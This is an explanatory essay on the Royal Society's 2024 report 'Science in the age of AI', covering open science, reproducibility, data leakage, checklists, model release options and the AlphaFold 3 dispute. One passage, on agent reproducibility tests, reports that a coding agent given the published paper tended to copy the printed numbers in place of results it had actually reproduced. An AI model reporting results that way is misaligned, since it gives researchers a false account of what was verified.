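# Open science and research integrity in the Royal Society's "Science in the age of AI" (2024)

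## The report, its authors and its evidence

The Royal Society's *Science in the age of AI* (2024) is a policy report on how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing scientific research. The Society is the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, and it also funds research and publishes journals. It draws on its members, the Fellows, who come from academia, industry, charities and the public sector, to advise British, European and international policymakers. The report was published on 28 May 2024. In an accompanying press release, *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), the Society warned that relying too much on opaque AI systems could make findings less reliable and less useful for practical problems.

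A working group under Alison Noble, an engineer at the University of Oxford, asked how AI is transforming the methods and nature of research, what opportunities, limitations and risks it brings, and how governments, universities, companies and funders can best support its use. The report covers much more than research integrity, with chapters on skills and the private sector, and case studies of climate science, materials science and the diagnosis of rare diseases.

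The report's central finding on integrity, given in the executive summary, is that the black-box and potentially proprietary nature of AI tools limits the reproducibility of research that relies on them. The working group cautiously adds that open science "could help address these challenges".

### Basic terms

Open science is the practice of making papers, data, code, methods and materials available for others to check and reuse. On this subject, the working group relies on the Recommendation on Open Science by UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the text on 23 November 2021. It was the first international standard-setting instrument on open science, and according to UNESCO 193 countries adopted it. The Recommendation is not a treaty, but it asks states to act, by legislation where necessary, and to report on what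 they have done. The Society presented its own report in Paris on 6 June 2024 at UNESCO's *Open Science & AI* (2024), an event on how the two fields affect each other.

UNESCO's definition of open science covers open access to knowledge, collaboration among scientists and the participation of people outside the scientific community. Its provisions on code and on exceptions matter more for AI. UNESCO says that replication generally requires open data and open specifications of the environment in which the code runs, as well as the source code. Access should be as open as possible, and any restriction has to be proportionate and justified. The accepted grounds include national security, privacy, confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property. UNESCO also provides for sharing with selected users under defined criteria, and for restrictions that tighten or loosen over time. A company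 that keeps a model closed to protect its intellectual property can therefore cite the same document as a researcher who wants access to it, and their dispute becomes one about whether the restriction is proportionate.

UNESCO's Recommendation lists five kinds of open scientific knowledge: publications, research data, educational resources, software with its source code, and hardware. It has no separate category for trained AI models. A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone who has them to run and alter the model. Weights are not source code in the usual sense, because no programmer wrote them, and they are not the data from which the model learned. It is therefore open to interpretation how far a duty to share code and data extends to weights.

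Reproducibility is the ability of independent researchers to repeat a study and get the same result. Reproducing AI work requires the code, the data and the computing conditions, which is close to UNESCO's list. A reproducible result can still be wrong. If a team trains a model on badly labelled images and shares everything, a second team can get the same accuracy figure from the same bad labels, but it also has the material it needs to find the mistake.

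A black-box model gives useful outputs, but its users cannot see or explain how it reaches them. A proprietary model belongs to a company that does not publish its weights, training data or design. Models are often both, but they can be one without the other. A university group may publish every weight of a large neural network and still be unable to explain why it classed a scan as a tumour, while a company may keep secret a simple scoring formula that its engineers fully understand. Denisse Albornoz, a senior policy adviser at the Royal Society, made this distinction in remarks that UNESCO published. Albornoz said that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, is "opaque by nature", and that if the models are also proprietary, outsiders cannot scrutinise them or learn how representative they are. Openness directly addresses the secrecy of proprietary models, but it is much less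 certain to make black-box models explainable.

### Origins in earlier work by the Society

The Society supported openness long before it turned to AI. *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) defined open science as open data, open access to publications and effective communication of their contents. This definition is narrower than UNESCO's and relates more directly to checking results. The Society's journals then required data, code and research materials to be available as a condition of publication.

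In September 2021 the Royal Society set out this record in written evidence to a parliamentary committee's inquiry into reproducibility and research integrity. It objected to the inquiry's use of the term "reproducibility crisis", arguing that the phrase presupposed the scale of the problem and that people acting in bad faith could use it to undermine trust in science. It also pointed out that attention had stayed on the biomedical and social sciences, where researchers disagreed on whether there was a crisis.

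One paragraph of the evidence concerns machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from examples instead of following fixed rules. The Society said it posed a particular challenge for reproducibility that might grow. Researchers need to be able to explain how they obtained a result, but the people who design and use black-box models may not understand how the models produce their outputs. Models may also fail to carry over from one dataset to another. Here the Society named explainable AI as the remedy, meaning methods that give people an accessible explanation of how a system conducts its analysis.

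The 2024 press release refers to a growing body of irreproducible studies based on AI and machine learning, a firmer statement than anything about AI in the 2021 evidence. The working group still counts the lack of explainability among the barriers, but its main answer is now open science. This change matters because explainable AI addresses opaque models, while openness mainly addresses secrecy and poor documentation.

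### The working group

Noble is Technikos Professor of Biomedical Engineering at Oxford and a vice president of the Royal Society. She specialises in AI for medical imaging, particularly ultrasound. According to the University of Oxford, she co-founded Intelligent Ultrasound, a spin-out company for AI-enabled ultrasound that GE Healthcare bought in 2024. Medical imaging is a useful background for this subject because patient data are sensitive and mistakes can harm people. In the press release, Noble said that researchers in health care have always had to balance confidentiality against transparency. She also suggested thinking of AI systems almost as scientific peers, with potentially valuable insights that other scientists would expect to be able to verify. She added that this is not always possible with current AI studies.

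The other members came from several disciplines and from industry. Peter Dayan is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, and Sabina Leonelli is a philosopher of science who has written extensively on research data and openness. Paul Beasley works for Siemens and Abigail Sellen for Microsoft, companies that develop AI and have their own reasons for keeping parts of it closed. The Royal Society states that members acted as individuals, did not represent their employers, and declared potential conflicts of interest. The recommendations therefore don't commit Siemens or Microsoft to anything, but the arrangement was sensible because the group needed to know why firms withhold models.

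### The evidence and what it can show

The Society gathered its material over roughly fourteen months. It held more than 30 interviews between August 2022 and June 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during this period, in November 2022. Its roundtables included one on reproducibility in April 2023 and one in July 2023 on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. In October 2023 it ran a workshop on the risks of AI with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the UK's science ministry. The Society says more than 100 researchers from different disciplines contributed.

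The Society also commissioned three reviews. One is a taxonomy of the uses of AI in science, and another is a historical study of how disruptive technologies have changed science and society. The third, by the consultancy IP Pragmatics, covers international patent filings up to 2021. It attributes about 62% of the patent landscape to China and finds that about 74% of all AI patent filings came in the previous five years. These figures show where inventors are active and how quickly interest has grown, but not whether AI-based studies hold up when repeated.

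The report's evidence on research integrity consists of expert opinion and existing literature, with no new measurements. Such evidence can still be useful. Scientists who use AI every day know which obstacles they meet, and they may notice a problem years before anyone publishes a study of it. Interviews across many disciplines can also show that a difficulty in medical imaging, for example, has a counterpart in climate modelling.

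The same evidence cannot show how common irreproducible AI studies are, whether they are more common than irreproducible studies of other kinds, or whether openness reduces their number. Testing the effect of openness would require a comparison, for instance between papers that shared code and data and similar papers that did not, and the working group did not make one. There is probably some selection bias too. Fellows of the Royal Society are senior and unusually successful scientists, and people who accept an invitation to a roundtable on reproducibility are likely to think it a serious problem already. Agreement among 100 contributors is also weaker evidence if many of them have read the same few papers.

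The Society describes the report as peer-reviewed, which gives some assurance that the working group represented the literature fairly, although reviewers of a policy report do not add data to it. By 2024 the Society had been recommending open science for twelve years, as an adviser and as a publisher with its own data policy, so its support in this report should not count as independent confirmation. On factual questions, the report's case depends on the quality of the studies the working group cites.

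### Recommendations, structure and limits

The working group makes four recommendations:

1. Governments, research funders and AI developers should widen access to the infrastructure that AI research needs.
2. Funders and AI developers should give priority to making scientific AI tools accessible and easy to use.
3. Research funders and scientific communities should hold AI-based research to the principles and practices of open science.
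4. Scientific communities should become able to oversee the AI systems used in science and ensure that their use is ethical and serves the public good.

The headline wording of the first two recommendations mentions AI developers, but that of the third, on open science, and the fourth, on oversight, does not. Funders and scientific communities can set conditions for the researchers they support, but they have far less influence over a company whose proprietary model those researchers use. The press release partly addresses this problem by giving the example of agreements to make training data available to researchers, which would need the companies' consent.

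The report's chapter on research integrity is about results that other researchers cannot reproduce. Fabricated content, such as invented data or text that looks scientific, appears three chapters later, under research ethics and safety. Many readers would expect to find it under integrity, since fabrication is a classic form of research misconduct. In its 2021 evidence, the Royal Society had treated honest error and deliberate falsification together, as two causes of irreproducible research that are hard to tell apart in practice and may have the same outcome. Because the report separates them, someone who read only the integrity chapter would learn how sharing code and data can expose an honest mistake, but little about what happens when the shared data are fake.

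The working group states that it left out artificial general intelligence (usually understood as AI that matches human abilities across most tasks), the provision of high-performance computing, and a detailed account of the skills researchers will need. Leaving out computing is somewhat awkward, since the first recommendation is about infrastructure. More important for the case for openness, the Royal Society lists among its questions for future research which parts of an AI system need intellectual property protection, and how that protection interacts with open science. It also leaves open how technical standards could help with reproducibility. The working group therefore recommends openness without having settled what a company may legitimately keep secret.

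Another limit is that the evidence predates AI agents that can plan a study and carry out many of its steps with little human direction. Noble's comparison of AI with a scientific peer assumes that a human researcher is running the study and has time to check what the AI contributes. In *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, an essay in *Daedalus* (Winter/Spring 2026), Noble returned to reproducibility, openness and integrity. Noble mentioned early demonstrations of systems that automate entire discovery processes, but expected the tools in use to remain mainly assistive for the foreseeable future.

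## Why AI-based results are hard to check, and what openness can fix

The working group gives several reasons why other researchers struggle to repeat AI-based studies, and openness helps with only some of them.

### Barriers to repeating a study

Researchers often accept an opaque model because it predicts better than a simpler one. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results to estimate a probability, so a doctor can see how much a patient's age raised the estimated risk. A deep neural network may have millions of weights, and a doctor cannot read the effect of age from them in this way. Noble (2026), in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, adds that opacity makes it easier for researchers to accept a wrong conclusion, particularly one that matches their hypothesis.

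Poor documentation is a more ordinary barrier to checking results. In Recommendation 3, the Royal Society says that researchers release too little information about their methods, code, data and computing environments. Even small omissions matter, because a different software version or random starting point can change a result. Recent papers still have this problem. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Only 20 of the papers stated clearly enough how much computing the experiment needed, and the team had to estimate it for the rest.

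Even when researchers share everything, others may lack the computing power to check the result. Retraining a large model takes specialised chips that many universities don't have, and the Society presents wider access to computing partly as a way to make reproducibility possible on a larger scale. Researchers who use medical data can also face fees for secure environments, where they analyse sensitive data without taking copies away. Noble says that these fees favour industry and well-funded groups.

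According to Noble, there are also too few highly skilled computational scientists for every team of domain experts to have one. The Society wants all scientists to be trained to recognise when a team needs specialist help, but career incentives work against such training. The Royal Society describes pressure on researchers to be "good at AI" at the expense of being "good at science", and lists limited rewards for open science among the barriers. A junior researcher who spends three months repeating someone else's study may get little credit for it in a job application.

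### Data leakage

Data leakage is an error in which information from the test data reaches the model during training, which inflates its measured accuracy. Suppose a hospital has ten scans from each of 100 patients, half of whom have a disease. A researcher shuffles the 1,000 scans, trains a model on 800 and tests it on the other 200. Almost every test scan comes from a patient whose other scans are in the training set. The model can do well by matching the shape of a patient's ribs to that patient's diagnosis, and the researcher reports 95% accuracy. At a second hospital, where every patient is new to the model, accuracy drops to 70%. The researcher should have divided the data by patient, with 80 patients for training and 20 for testing. A colleague who reran the original code on the original scans would get 95% again and would not discover the error.

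Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a real study with this flaw. It predicted gene mutations from tissue images and used the same patients for training and testing. The two Princeton computer scientists define leakage more broadly than textbooks usually do, and sort it into eight types in three groups. First, a team may fail to keep training and test data apart, for instance by using the whole dataset to choose the most useful variables. Second, it may include an input that reveals the answer, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from patients' use of blood pressure drugs. Third, it may test the model on cases unlike those in its scientific claim, as in a study of autism diagnosis that left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest.

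Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed 22 papers, each of which had documented errors in its own field, and counted 294 affected studies across 17 fields. The working group uses this survey to show the scale of the problem, but misdescribes it. It says that leakage in one study may affect 294 papers, which reads as if a single faulty study had contaminated the others. Journals could deal with one faulty study by correcting it and the papers that relied on it, but hundreds of separate mistakes require a change in how researchers work.

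Kapoor and Narayanan's latest count is much higher. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a web page they updated in May 2024, lists 41 papers from 30 fields that found errors in a total of 648 studies. The total can't be read as an error rate, because the survey did not draw a systematic sample. Kapoor and Narayanan call it a lower bound, and most of the reviews they used examined only the text of papers and not the code. The proportion of studies with errors also varies widely between reviews. A review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, nearly a quarter of the 648, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122.

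Leakage also affects prominent papers. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, an AI Snake Oil newsletter post by researchers behind the checklist, mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had been cited over 600 times before anyone discovered the leakage.

### When the shared code contains the error

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research that uses machine learning to predict civil wars. Their search returned 124 papers, of which 12 tested a prediction on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading journals. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers and almost disappeared in the fourth.

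These papers would have passed a simple test of openness, since anyone could download the materials and get the same inflated figures. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct, which is a stricter standard than getting the same result twice. Openness was still essential because, according to Princeton University, a reader could not have found the errors from the papers alone.

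The case also weakens the usual defence of black-box models, which is that they are accurate enough to justify giving up some explanation. In civil war prediction, complex models offered almost no gain in accuracy over an older method that was easier to understand. It would be a mistake to generalise from one subfield, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that machine learning does help in others. Even so, reviewers should ask for a fair comparison with a simple model before accepting an opaque one.

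### The remedies in Recommendation 3

The Society asks funders and universities to pay for training in open science and to request reproducibility checklists and data sharing protocols in grant applications. A checklist lists what authors should report, such as how they divided their data. The Society's example of a field-specific standard is TRIPOD-AI, which covers models that diagnose disease or predict its course. CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging, and REFORMS covers science based on machine learning in general.

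The Society also wants universities and journals to credit researchers for datasets, documentation, failed results and preregistration, which means filing a plan of analysis before having the results. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees in advance to publish the outcome. This helps bring failed attempts to light, which sharing code does not. If ten teams try a method and only the successful one publishes, readers cannot learn about the nine failures from its code. The Society also proposes investment in open repositories for datasets, software versions and workflows.

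Preregistration offers weaker protection against leakage, because the researcher usually has the whole dataset from the start. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that, where possible, an independent party set a common task and keep the test set secret, as the organisers of modelling competitions do. This safeguard complicates a simple case for openness, because it depends on withholding some of the data.

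Drawing on its member Sabina Leonelli, the working group says that a single universal standard of reproducibility is undesirable. A physicist can run a simulation twice under almost identical conditions, for example, but an ecologist cannot repeat last summer's fieldwork. In Recommendation 3, the group similarly notes, with reference to UNESCO, that no one approach to openness suits every sector and region.

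This reservation is compatible with checklists that standardise the questions but allow different answers. Princeton University's template for REFORMS does this. Its developers do not demand strict adherence to every item and suggest that authors and referees decide which items are relevant. However, a careless author can declare an awkward item irrelevant, and a referee with no training in machine learning may agree.

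A checklist also depends on honest and competent answers. Kapoor and Narayanan designed the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions about leakage, and found that it would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers. They concede that nobody can verify the answers without the code, data and computing environment. A completed form might even give reviewers false confidence.

### Does sharing code and data work?

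Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, compared papers that shared both code and data with papers that shared only data, a comparison missing from the working group's evidence. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and excluded eight of the 30 because they could not obtain the data or hardware needed. They tried to repeat the other 22, spending at most 40 hours on each and not contacting the original authors. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data (86%) and five of the 15 that shared only data (33%).

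The gap is large, but the samples are very small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 49% to 97% with code and data and from about 15% to 58% with data alone. The definition of success was also generous. One paper counts towards the 86% although the team completed only one of its ten experiments. Gundersen and colleagues cite three other studies in which researchers ran shared code and could repeat only 25% to 32% of the work, so 86% is probably too high for shared code in general.

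Authors who share code may also be more careful in other respects, which would make sharing look more effective than it is. There is still good reason to expect some effect, because more than half of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously, and a reader with the code can see what the authors did.

Good documentation of data mattered more than tidy code. Reproduction failed in all five cases where the dataset online differed from the one in the paper, and in all four where the authors had not explained how they divided their data. Partial or badly documented code was much less of an obstacle if people could read it. This supports the Society's proposal to reward work on datasets. A clear account of how the data was divided would also help readers look for leakage.

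### Did checklists make the difference?

Gundersen was also a co-author of a much larger study of what AI researchers disclose. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used an LLM to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the reproducible share rose from 28% to 64%, but they did not try to reproduce any of the papers. They applied the rates from the earlier replication study, which for 2024 gives:

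0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

Here 0.64 is the share of papers with open code and data, and 0.27 is the share with open data only. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the seven old papers that produced the 86% figure.

The evidence on checklists is more direct. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, and three of the other conferences had followed by 2023, while the fifth adopted an optional statement. If these requirements had worked, reporting should have improved faster afterwards. Coakley and colleagues tracked seven items at five conferences and found faster improvement in only 15 of the 35 combinations, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.84). The exception was the description of hardware. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing their hardware grew by less than one percentage point a year before the checklist and by almost 12 after it.

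These results should lower expectations of checklists, but they are not conclusive. Some items had little room to improve, with open datasets in 91% of papers by 2024, and one conference had only two years of data after its checklist. The LLM also counted any link to code as open code, whatever the link led to. Most importantly, these papers are by AI researchers, among whom sharing was already becoming normal, so a checklist might achieve more in a hospital department where sharing is not the norm.

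### AI agents as checkers

Checking has become faster since the Society published its report. In *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science*, Bibal, Minton and colleagues (2025) chose a paper that had taken Gundersen's team 33 hours to reproduce. Two people using their AI tool each needed about an hour. This was an ideal case, because the project team had first acted as the paper's authors and supplied everything the tool found missing.

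By 2026 agents could do much of this work themselves. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the code and data from 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code got every result right in 78% of the papers and OpenAI's Codex in 36%. The researchers had selected results that people could already reproduce, so these figures measure the agents' skill, not the quality of social science. They also included ten tasks that were impossible because materials were missing, and both agents identified all ten. When the researchers added the published paper to the files, Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 63% because it tended to report the printed numbers instead.

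Success was much rarer in the test by Salunkhe and colleagues, which was not limited to papers whose results people had already reproduced. The best agent in each category reproduced 41% of papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights and 15% of those without code. These percentages will probably rise, because the four models tested were not the strongest of 2026, but shared code was also an advantage in the human replication study. Computing power was seldom the obstacle. Failed attempts used on average 29% of their computing allowance, although the test excluded experiments that needed more than 96 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

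Agents also make it possible to examine thousands of papers at once. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid's 2026 post for the AI company Hugging Face, describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 papers from another leading AI conference. They fully reproduced 266 papers, about 12%, and the automated judging marked at least one claim as falsified or contested in 23%. These verdicts also need checking, because independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers.

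Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, report that the organisers of that event withdrew one accusation because the agent had compared running times in different units. They used their own system at the STAI-X 2026 conference, where authors filled in a checklist for each of 36 accepted papers on how to reproduce every table and figure. An agent tried to follow the instructions, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise. They raised 20 issues in ten papers, and a paper with unresolved issues could not enter the proceedings. The reviewers eventually closed all 20, in some cases without full reproduction.

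Whether the code ran did not reliably show whether the authors had made a mistake. The authors did not need to do anything after 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks, for example because they might have declared that the data were private. They still needed to clarify or repair something after three of the 48 successful checks. A checklist of this kind is stronger than a form that nobody tests, and it addresses the working group's concerns about labour and skills. Noble writes that peer reviewers cannot verify AI models by reproducing them and have to trust the authors' descriptions. This is still normal, but STAI-X shows that a small conference can now do better.

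### Evaluation beyond openness

Publishing a black-box model's weights helps specialists study its inner workings, and some of their methods require the weights. The specialists still have to work out an explanation, because the weights alone do not provide one.

Shared files also can't show how a model will perform somewhere new. Kapoor and Narayanan cite work in which pneumonia-detection models trained on images from one hospital failed on images from another, because the hospitals produced them in subtly different ways. Researchers had to obtain images from the second hospital to discover this.

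Noble argues that researchers should rigorously analyse a model's bias, accuracy, safety and explainability (BASE). She complains that surprisingly few journals and conferences insist on this. Most require authors to report accuracy but only sometimes explainability, and the use of checklists such as CLAIM and REFORMS is still relatively new. Journals could ask for evidence on all four points even when authors cannot release their data, which makes this requirement in some ways easier to meet than full openness, but readers would have to rely more on the authors' word. Noble also describes a tension in medical imaging between researchers who insist on testing every new method on public data and those whose private data have no public equivalent.

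## Commercial secrecy and the risks of open release

Developers keep models and data closed mainly to protect a market position and to prevent misuse. "Science in the age of AI" discusses market position mainly in chapter four, on the private sector, and misuse mainly in chapter five, on ethics and safety. The two concerns call for different remedies. For example, a government could let a company publish a year late to protect its revenue, but a delay would not make a dangerous model safe to publish.

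### Telling the two reasons apart

Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding its model's weights for safety or for commercial reasons. The working group points out that developers often evaluate their own safeguards, so outsiders have no independent assessment they can use to check a claim that release would be dangerous.

Developers may also withhold information for both commercial and safety reasons. The Royal Society cites a 2023 interview in The Verge with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever about the company's decision to disclose very little about GPT-4. Sutskever gave both competition and safety as reasons, and said that competition mattered more at the time.

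The terms of access can suggest why a developer restricts it. A developer worried about misuse has reason to check who the users are and what they intend to do, while one protecting its market has reason to exclude competitors. Universities have competitive motives too. Noble writes that openness is hardest in disciplines made up of siloed groups "whose datasets are their assets and competitive edge".

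### The commercial argument

In chapter four, the working group is concerned that a few firms hold much of the data, computing power and talent that AI research needs. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A university group that wants to study such a model therefore usually needs a company's permission.

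Companies also set many of the benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, which gives them some influence over what counts as progress. If a benchmark for drug discovery contains mostly molecules relevant to profitable diseases, a model can score highly on it and still be of little use for neglected diseases.

Firms may also withdraw data once it becomes valuable. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023, although many social scientists relied on it for their research. Losing access can make it impossible to repeat a study that met every requirement of open science when it was published.

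The working group also describes companies filing patents in clusters, with Alphabet, Google's parent company, as its example. A cluster covers several related aspects of one technique, so a rival who designs around one patent may infringe another. However, a patent owner has to publish a description of how the invention works in return for exclusive rights for a limited period, which a company relying on trade secrets doesn't have to do. This only partly helps reproducibility, because the description doesn't usually include the weights or the training data.

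Partnerships with companies bring universities and institutes resources they could not afford alone. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes a recent example, in which Anthropic plans to build AI agents into scientists' daily analysis and experiments. Many researchers at the Allen Institute, a non-profit, were already using Anthropic's tools.

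Such arrangements can also create dependence. UNESCO's *Making AI more open could accelerate research and tech transfer* (2024) reports that Denisse Albornoz of the Royal Society warned at the June 2024 event on open science and AI that the private sector could end up "shaping and defining the research agenda" and make scientists dependent on its infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Science AI workbench* illustrates how such dependence might arise. A laboratory can connect its data and tools to the product and save its procedures there for later sessions. This is convenient, but each saved procedure makes it harder to change supplier.

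Noble argued at the same event that researchers need incentives to practise open science, and that collaboration between public and private bodies could help provide them. Laura-Joy Boulos of Saint Joseph University of Beirut suggested that researchers, who are better than companies at producing high-quality data, could supply it on condition that companies follow the research community's guidelines. This seems realistic only where the researchers hold data that a company cannot get elsewhere.

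Openness can also serve a company's commercial interests. UNESCO notes that IBM and Meta led an alliance of companies and research institutions to promote open AI. A firm that makes money from hardware, consulting or advertising can gain from a free model that reduces demand for its rivals' paid ones.

### Sensitive data and dual use

Some data can harm people or the environment if anyone can download them. Medical records can identify patients even with names removed, and a map of a rare bird's nesting sites would help egg collectors as well as conservationists.

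Models also carry a risk of dual use, meaning that someone could use a tool built for a beneficial purpose to cause harm. The working group is most concerned about chemistry and biology. It cites drug discovery researchers who showed that a model designed to help find medicines could also propose toxic substances. Publishing such a model in full would help other scientists check it, but it would also help anyone who wanted to misuse it.

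The Royal Society acknowledges in its recommendations that the misuse of open science practices could increase safety and security risks, and says further work is needed on how to minimise the risks of releasing models and data openly. It also wants funders to support classifications of AI risk for particular fields, starting with sensitive ones. Without such a classification, a journal editor who receives a paper on protein design has little basis for deciding whether a request to withhold the code is reasonable.

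### Degrees of access

As a compromise, the working group proposes opening models gradually, with guidance and safeguards against credible risks. It relies on Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which sets out six options from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman had earlier worked on the release of OpenAI's GPT-2.

| Option | What outsiders can check | Developer's control over misuse |
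|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer publishes about the model | Strongest, unless someone steals the weights |
| Staged release | More with each new version | The developer can stop between stages but cannot recall weights already published |
| Hosted access, through a website | Individual outputs | The developer can monitor users, refuse requests and close the service |
| Access through a programming interface | Large numbers of outputs, enough for systematic tests | Similar, but with more requests to supervise |
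| Downloadable | The weights and the model's inner workings | Mostly limited to a licence, which is hard to enforce |
| Fully open | The training data and code as well | Almost none after release |

The largest change comes when a model becomes downloadable, because the developer cannot reverse it. Downloadable weights also help with reproducibility, because a researcher can keep the same version indefinitely. A company can update a hosted model without telling anyone, so a result from March may be impossible to repeat in June. But an outsider who has the weights and not the training data would still struggle to discover data leakage. Release options that make research easier to check therefore leave the developer with less control, and the best option for checking leaves almost none.

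Unlike the other options, staged release is a process over time. OpenAI published four increasingly large versions of GPT-2 between February and November 2019, and looked for signs of misuse before each step. The method works only if someone is looking for harm and is willing to stop further releases. It is also better at detecting common, visible misuse such as spam than at detecting a rare attempt to do something catastrophic.

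A developer can offer different users different levels of access. It could let the public use a model through a website and give a few independent scientists the weights and training data under a confidentiality agreement, which would fit UNESCO's provision for sharing with selected users. This would also ease the problem of developers judging their own safeguards, as long as the developer did not choose the scientists.

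### Access without handing over the data

The Royal Society recommends analysing sensitive data in secure settings, which it calls trusted research environments. Noble describes a wider move in fields such as health care from sharing data to granting access to it. Institutions used to send raw data to one another, usually under a data-sharing agreement. In the newer model, the data stay where they originated, with tighter controls on privacy and security.

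Controlled access can preserve much of the benefit of openness. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for analysing health records, keeps patients' data closed but publishes all the code that researchers run on them. Anyone can check the code for mistakes, and a second team with approval can run it again. But readers without approval still have to trust the people who have it.

Federated learning goes further, as no central team ever holds all the data. Noble explains the steps. A coordinator sends a model to each participating site, such as a hospital. The hospital trains it on its own records and returns the updated weights, but not the records, and the coordinator combines the updates into a new shared model. In the most common version, each site counts in proportion to the size of its dataset. With three hospitals that have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans, the new weights are:

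w = 0.1w₁ + 0.3w₂ + 0.6w₃

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights the three hospitals return. The coordinator then sends w to all three hospitals and the process starts again.

Noble cites COVID-19 analysis as one use but says there have been few others in real research. The method is difficult when there are few sites and their data differ greatly, and every site needs enough computing power. Errors are also harder to find. If a patient has had scans at two of the hospitals, data leakage can occur between the sites, and nobody can see both sets of records to detect it.

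### The proposal to mandate release

The boldest proposal in Recommendation 3 is that policymakers consider ways to deter closed ecosystems for AI in science. The Royal Society's example is "mandating the responsible release of benchmarks, training data, and methodologies" from industry-led research. Model weights are not on the list, perhaps because of the safety concerns. However, a competent team with the data and a full description of the method may be able to build a similar model.

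No government appears to have adopted such a mandate by December 2026. The nearest measures require only a summary of the training data. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish one, but it exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, which are the ones the working group had most in mind. A California law in force since January 2026 similarly requires a summary from developers of generative AI.

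A mandate would be hard to design. The working group does not define "responsible", and if companies decided what they could responsibly release, the rule would change little. If it covered only published research, companies could avoid it by publishing less. A more workable version might require companies to deposit their materials with an independent body, which would decide who may see them. Journals could do something similar without new laws by refusing papers whose central claims no independent scientist has been able to test.

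### AlphaFold 3

A dispute over this question was under way when the Society published its report. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Alphabet also owns. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 with a detailed outline of the method but without the code or weights. Scientists could make a limited number of non-commercial predictions a day on a website, which did not accept most potential drug molecules. DeepMind had released the code of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, in 2021.

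More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter to *Nature* protesting that readers could not test or build on the claims, and that the journal had not applied its own policy on code. *Nature*'s editors replied that they sometimes make exceptions, for instance because of biosecurity, and that without such exceptions companies would leave much of their research unpublished. DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts, but its vice president Pushmeet Kohli also spoke of protecting Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery.

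In November 2024 DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial use and offered the weights to academics who applied for them. Because these terms mainly separated academic from commercial users, they suggest that DeepMind restricted access more to protect its market position than to prevent misuse. A university address is weak evidence that someone is harmless, and a drug company is not an obvious biosecurity threat.

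Rivals soon released similar models. Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November under a licence that allows commercial use. The OpenFold consortium followed with a preview of OpenFold3 in 2025. These teams could work quickly because the paper described the method in detail and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists have deposited over decades, provided most of the training data. The protest probably hastened DeepMind's release, but the archive did more to prevent a monopoly.

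That advantage may not last. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported results from a new drug design system that it said was far more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on difficult cases, but it did not disclose how the system works. Drug companies also own many unpublished protein structures. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson are among those that agreed to improve OpenFold3 by federated learning on their private structures, which shows that competitors can cooperate without releasing their data. However, the participating companies will benefit first, and outsiders cannot check the training data.

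### Restricting biological training data

The Protein Data Bank shows the value of open biological data, but since 2025 researchers have debated whether some of this data is too dangerous to use for training AI models. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released its genome model Evo 2 with open weights, code and training data. The institute had left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so the model performed poorly on them.

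This approach keeps nearly everything open to scrutiny, but it makes the model less useful to people who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs. Because the weights are public, someone else can also train the model further on the data its developers left out. Later tests of open genome models found that, for this reason, exclusion was not a reliable safeguard.

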